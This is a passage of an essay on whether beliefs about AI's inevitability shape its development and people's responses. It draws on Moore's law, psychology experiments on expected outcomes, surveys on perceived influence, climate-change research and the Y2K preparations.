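A country can start racing because of what it believes about a rival, even if the rival isn't racing. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, most of which the physicist Leo Szilard had written. The letter warned that very powerful uranium bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. It eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb.

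The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission only months before. By the end of 1944, American investigators had captured German papers showing that Germany had no bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued anyway. Once a project has thousands of staff and a powerful sponsor, it may continue even without the belief that started it.

### Moore's law as a target

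Moore's law is the best-known prediction that helped make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that a technical trend like this can persist partly because engineers and investors expect it to. Mollick (2006) also treats Moore's law as a key example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and describes how foreign competition helped establish it as a fact in the industry.

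The expectation that transistors would keep shrinking helped companies coordinate. A firm designing a processor to sell in four years had to guess how small transistors would be by then, as did the makers of lithography machines and design software. Any of them could lose money by being too early or too late. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps, so each company knew what the others were aiming for. A company that missed the target could expect a competitor to meet it.

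Moore agreed that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Bits&Chips). IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about the law was inevitable, and credits market incentives and decades of work by engineers.

Belief alone was not enough to make Moore's prediction come true, though. According to Bits&Chips, the engineer Carver Mead made the prediction more credible by showing that transistors worked better as they got smaller, when many people had assumed the opposite. If they had worked worse, a roadmap could not have fixed that. Intel had more reason than anyone to keep to Moore's schedule, but it planned to sell chips made with its 10-nanometre process by about 2016 and didn't ship them in large numbers until 2019.

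The Technium raises the possibility that such curves reveal a deeper trend. It describes a curve drawn before the space age that correctly indicated when rockets would reach orbit and the Moon. People landed on the Moon about a third of a century earlier than enthusiasts such as Arthur C. Clarke had expected. But continued landings depended on government funding, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972 because the American government stopped paying for it.

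Moore's law therefore supports a weaker claim than Fisher and Severini's. A shared expectation can set the pace of a technology that is physically possible and customers want to buy. Something similar may be happening in AI, where investors who expect models to keep improving help pay for the data centres used to improve them. If investors lost that expectation, progress would probably slow, even if nothing else changed.

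### Experiments on outcomes that people expect

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested whether people come to like an outcome more when they think it is bound to happen. Shortly before the American election of 2000, they gave each of 288 people a forecast, ranging from an easy win for George W. Bush to an easy win for Al Gore, and asked how desirable it would be for each man to become president. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when the forecast favoured him, even if he belonged to the other party. People who supported neither party showed no such change. In a second study, about 200 students reacted similarly to a possible change in tuition fees, but only when the change was large.

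Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) compared how people react to restrictions that are certain and restrictions that are nearly certain. They told some participants that a new restriction, such as a lower speed limit in cities, would definitely take effect, and told others that there was a small chance it wouldn't. People who thought the restriction was certain liked it more than a control group did and cared less about the freedom they would lose. People who saw a small chance of avoiding it liked it less than the control group did and cared more about that freedom.

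Laurin (2018) then studied real changes, comparing people's views in the days before and after each one took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it took effect. Ontario smokers remembered having smoked less in the places where a new law banned it. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more positively just after his 2017 inauguration than just before.

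None of these studies was about AI. If people reacted to AI similarly, those who thought superintelligence was certain would come to dislike it less, while those who saw even a small chance of stopping it would oppose it more strongly. Companies would then have a reason to say that superintelligence is certain, and campaigners to show that it isn't. But the findings may not apply to superintelligence, which lacks the set date and clear meaning of a speed limit. The experiments also mainly measured attitudes and memories, so they don't show whether anyone would vote, protest or invest differently.

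The three papers also come from a small circle of researchers, and none seems to have had a large independent replication. A different experiment by Laurin, Kay, Fitzsimons and a colleague had suggested that reading about order in nature makes people more willing to pursue their goals. When the Many Labs 2 project (2018) repeated it with thousands of participants, it found no effect.

The pattern in Laurin's field studies has some independent support. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) found that people object more strongly to restrictive policies before they take effect than afterwards. They attribute this mainly to people paying more attention to what they will lose when a policy is only planned.

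### Do people think they can influence AI?

Many people feel they have little influence over AI. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed about 1,000 people in Britain and found that respondents felt unable to affect how AI developed. Some blamed the power of companies or governments, and others thought nobody could stop technology. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 found that about six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their own lives, and more than half wanted more control.

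These answers don't show that the public thinks AI is inevitable. A person can reasonably believe that she has no influence over AI and that Congress has a great deal. Surveys would be more useful if they asked separately how much influence respondents, their government and several governments acting together have over AI. They should also ask what respondents would be willing to do, because neither survey shows whether people who feel powerless are less likely to sign a petition or write to a politician.

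The closest evidence comes from research on climate change. Mayer and Smith (2019) found in survey data from many countries that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to change their behaviour or accept higher costs to limit it. The belief may have discouraged them, or some may have adopted it to excuse their existing inaction. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

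### Giving up and relaxing

Fatalists think that nothing they do will help. Complacent people think that things will work out, or that somebody else will deal with the problem. Both may do nothing, but a fatalist needs evidence that some action works, while a complacent person needs evidence that the danger is real or that nobody is dealing with it. Telling a fatalist that AI is even more dangerous than she thought may only make her feel more helpless.

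Good news can make people more complacent. Hornsey and Fielding (2016) gave people different messages about progress in limiting carbon emissions. Those who read the optimistic message became less worried about climate change and, as a result, less motivated to act. Announcements that AI companies have agreed to slow down could have the same effect on voters, particularly if the agreements are voluntary.

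Complacency can also be a reasonable response to having many other people around. Suppose n companies discover the same flaw in a safety test that they all use. If at least one reports it, every company gains a benefit b, but the company that reports it pays a cost c. A company that stays silent still benefits unless all the others stay silent too. If q is the chance that each stays silent, the companies have no reason to change what they are doing when:

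qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

Suppose the cost is a fifth of the benefit. With two companies, each stays silent 20% of the time, so there is a 4% chance that neither reports the flaw. With ten companies, each stays silent about 84% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports it rises to about 17%. Every company wants somebody to report it, but the more companies there are, the more each relies on the others. Making one of them responsible for reporting would solve the problem.

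Fatalism often comes from considering too few people's options. Someone with no good options may still be able to persuade somebody who has them. Grace criticises Americans who conclude that nobody can slow AI because China would carry on if the United States stopped. She points out that if the United States would accept a mutual slowdown but can't risk stopping alone, China is in an excellent position to propose one.

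Talking about AI as an unstoppable force doesn't always lead to fatalism. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one text each by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and DAIR, a research institute concerned with AI's present harms. It finds deterministic ideas in all three, but each text also calls for action. MIRI wants the world to be able to switch off dangerous AI development, Andreessen wants free markets and faster growth, and DAIR wants communities to have power over research.

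Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic". That term is too strong, because MIRI predicts disaster unless governments intervene, while a fatalist would predict it regardless. Oldenburg and Papyshev also worry that deterministic ideas narrow the choices governments consider. This is plausible, but they say they don't show how such ideas reach policymakers.

Technology and Society makes a similar complaint about Bernie Sanders, who described AI in an October 2025 video as a force that would transform society. But in the same video Sanders proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, and less than a year later he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. He evidently didn't think that describing AI as a powerful force meant accepting all its effects.

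The essay is more convincing when it suggests that so many experts have warned about so many technologies since 1945 that people may become numb and ignore the warnings, though it offers no measurements of this. But some of the warnings it lists led to action. Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides in 1962, and the United States banned most uses of DDT ten years later. Ralph Nader criticised the safety of cars in 1965, and Congress passed a car safety law the next year. In both cases the public could see a specific product and a specific remedy, which is harder with AI that doesn't exist yet.

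### Thinking we have more control than we do

People can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate their control. Langer (1975) ran an office lottery with one-dollar tickets, in which choosing a ticket did not affect the chance of winning. Employees who had chosen their ticket later wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who had been assigned one wanted $1.96.

A government can make this mistake with a real policy that works less well than it hopes. On 31 January 2020, Italy stopped flights from China to keep out Covid. Three weeks later, doctors found an outbreak near Milan that had probably been spreading for some time, and hospitals soon ran short of protective equipment and intensive-care beds. We can't tell how much the ban reassured officials, but they could have used those three weeks to buy supplies.

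A government might trust export controls to keep an AI hacking tool away from criminals, and so leave security flaws in its hospitals' software unfixed. If somebody then released a similar model openly, the hospitals would have no defence against it. The earlier budget calculations show how large the losses from this kind of misjudgement can be. The government could avoid much of the danger by asking what would happen if its controls failed next month.

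### Can accepting something help us prepare for it?

The Stoics compared a person to a dog tied to a moving cart, which will go where the cart goes whether it walks willingly or is dragged. O'Keefe warns against taking this to mean that our choices affect only how we reach a fixed outcome, since Chrysippus thought that many outcomes come about through our choices. But that reading is roughly right for a development that really is near-inevitable. A hospital that can't prevent criminals from having better hacking tools in 2028 can still make sure its backups work.

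Certainty that a problem is coming can make people prepare rather than give up, as it did before the year 2000. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900. Nobody could postpone the date, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Few serious failures followed, but people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary, because some countries that did much less also had few problems.

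Programmers knew exactly when the Y2K problem would arrive, what might go wrong and how to fix it, and each company was responsible for its own computers. People preparing for AGI know much less. A hospital manager can't do anything with the statement that AGI is coming, but she can act on a warning that criminals will probably be able to find flaws in her patient records system by next summer, if it comes with instructions for fixing them.

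Researchers could directly test how people respond to claims about AI. They could tell one group that AI able to do most office jobs will certainly arrive by 2035, another that it probably will, and a third that governments could still prevent it. Everyone would then receive ten dollars to keep or divide between a campaign for a ban and a fund for retraining workers. If the first group gave more to the retraining fund than the other groups did, accepting AI's arrival would have motivated them to prepare. If they kept more of the money, the researchers could ask whether they thought giving was useless or unnecessary.
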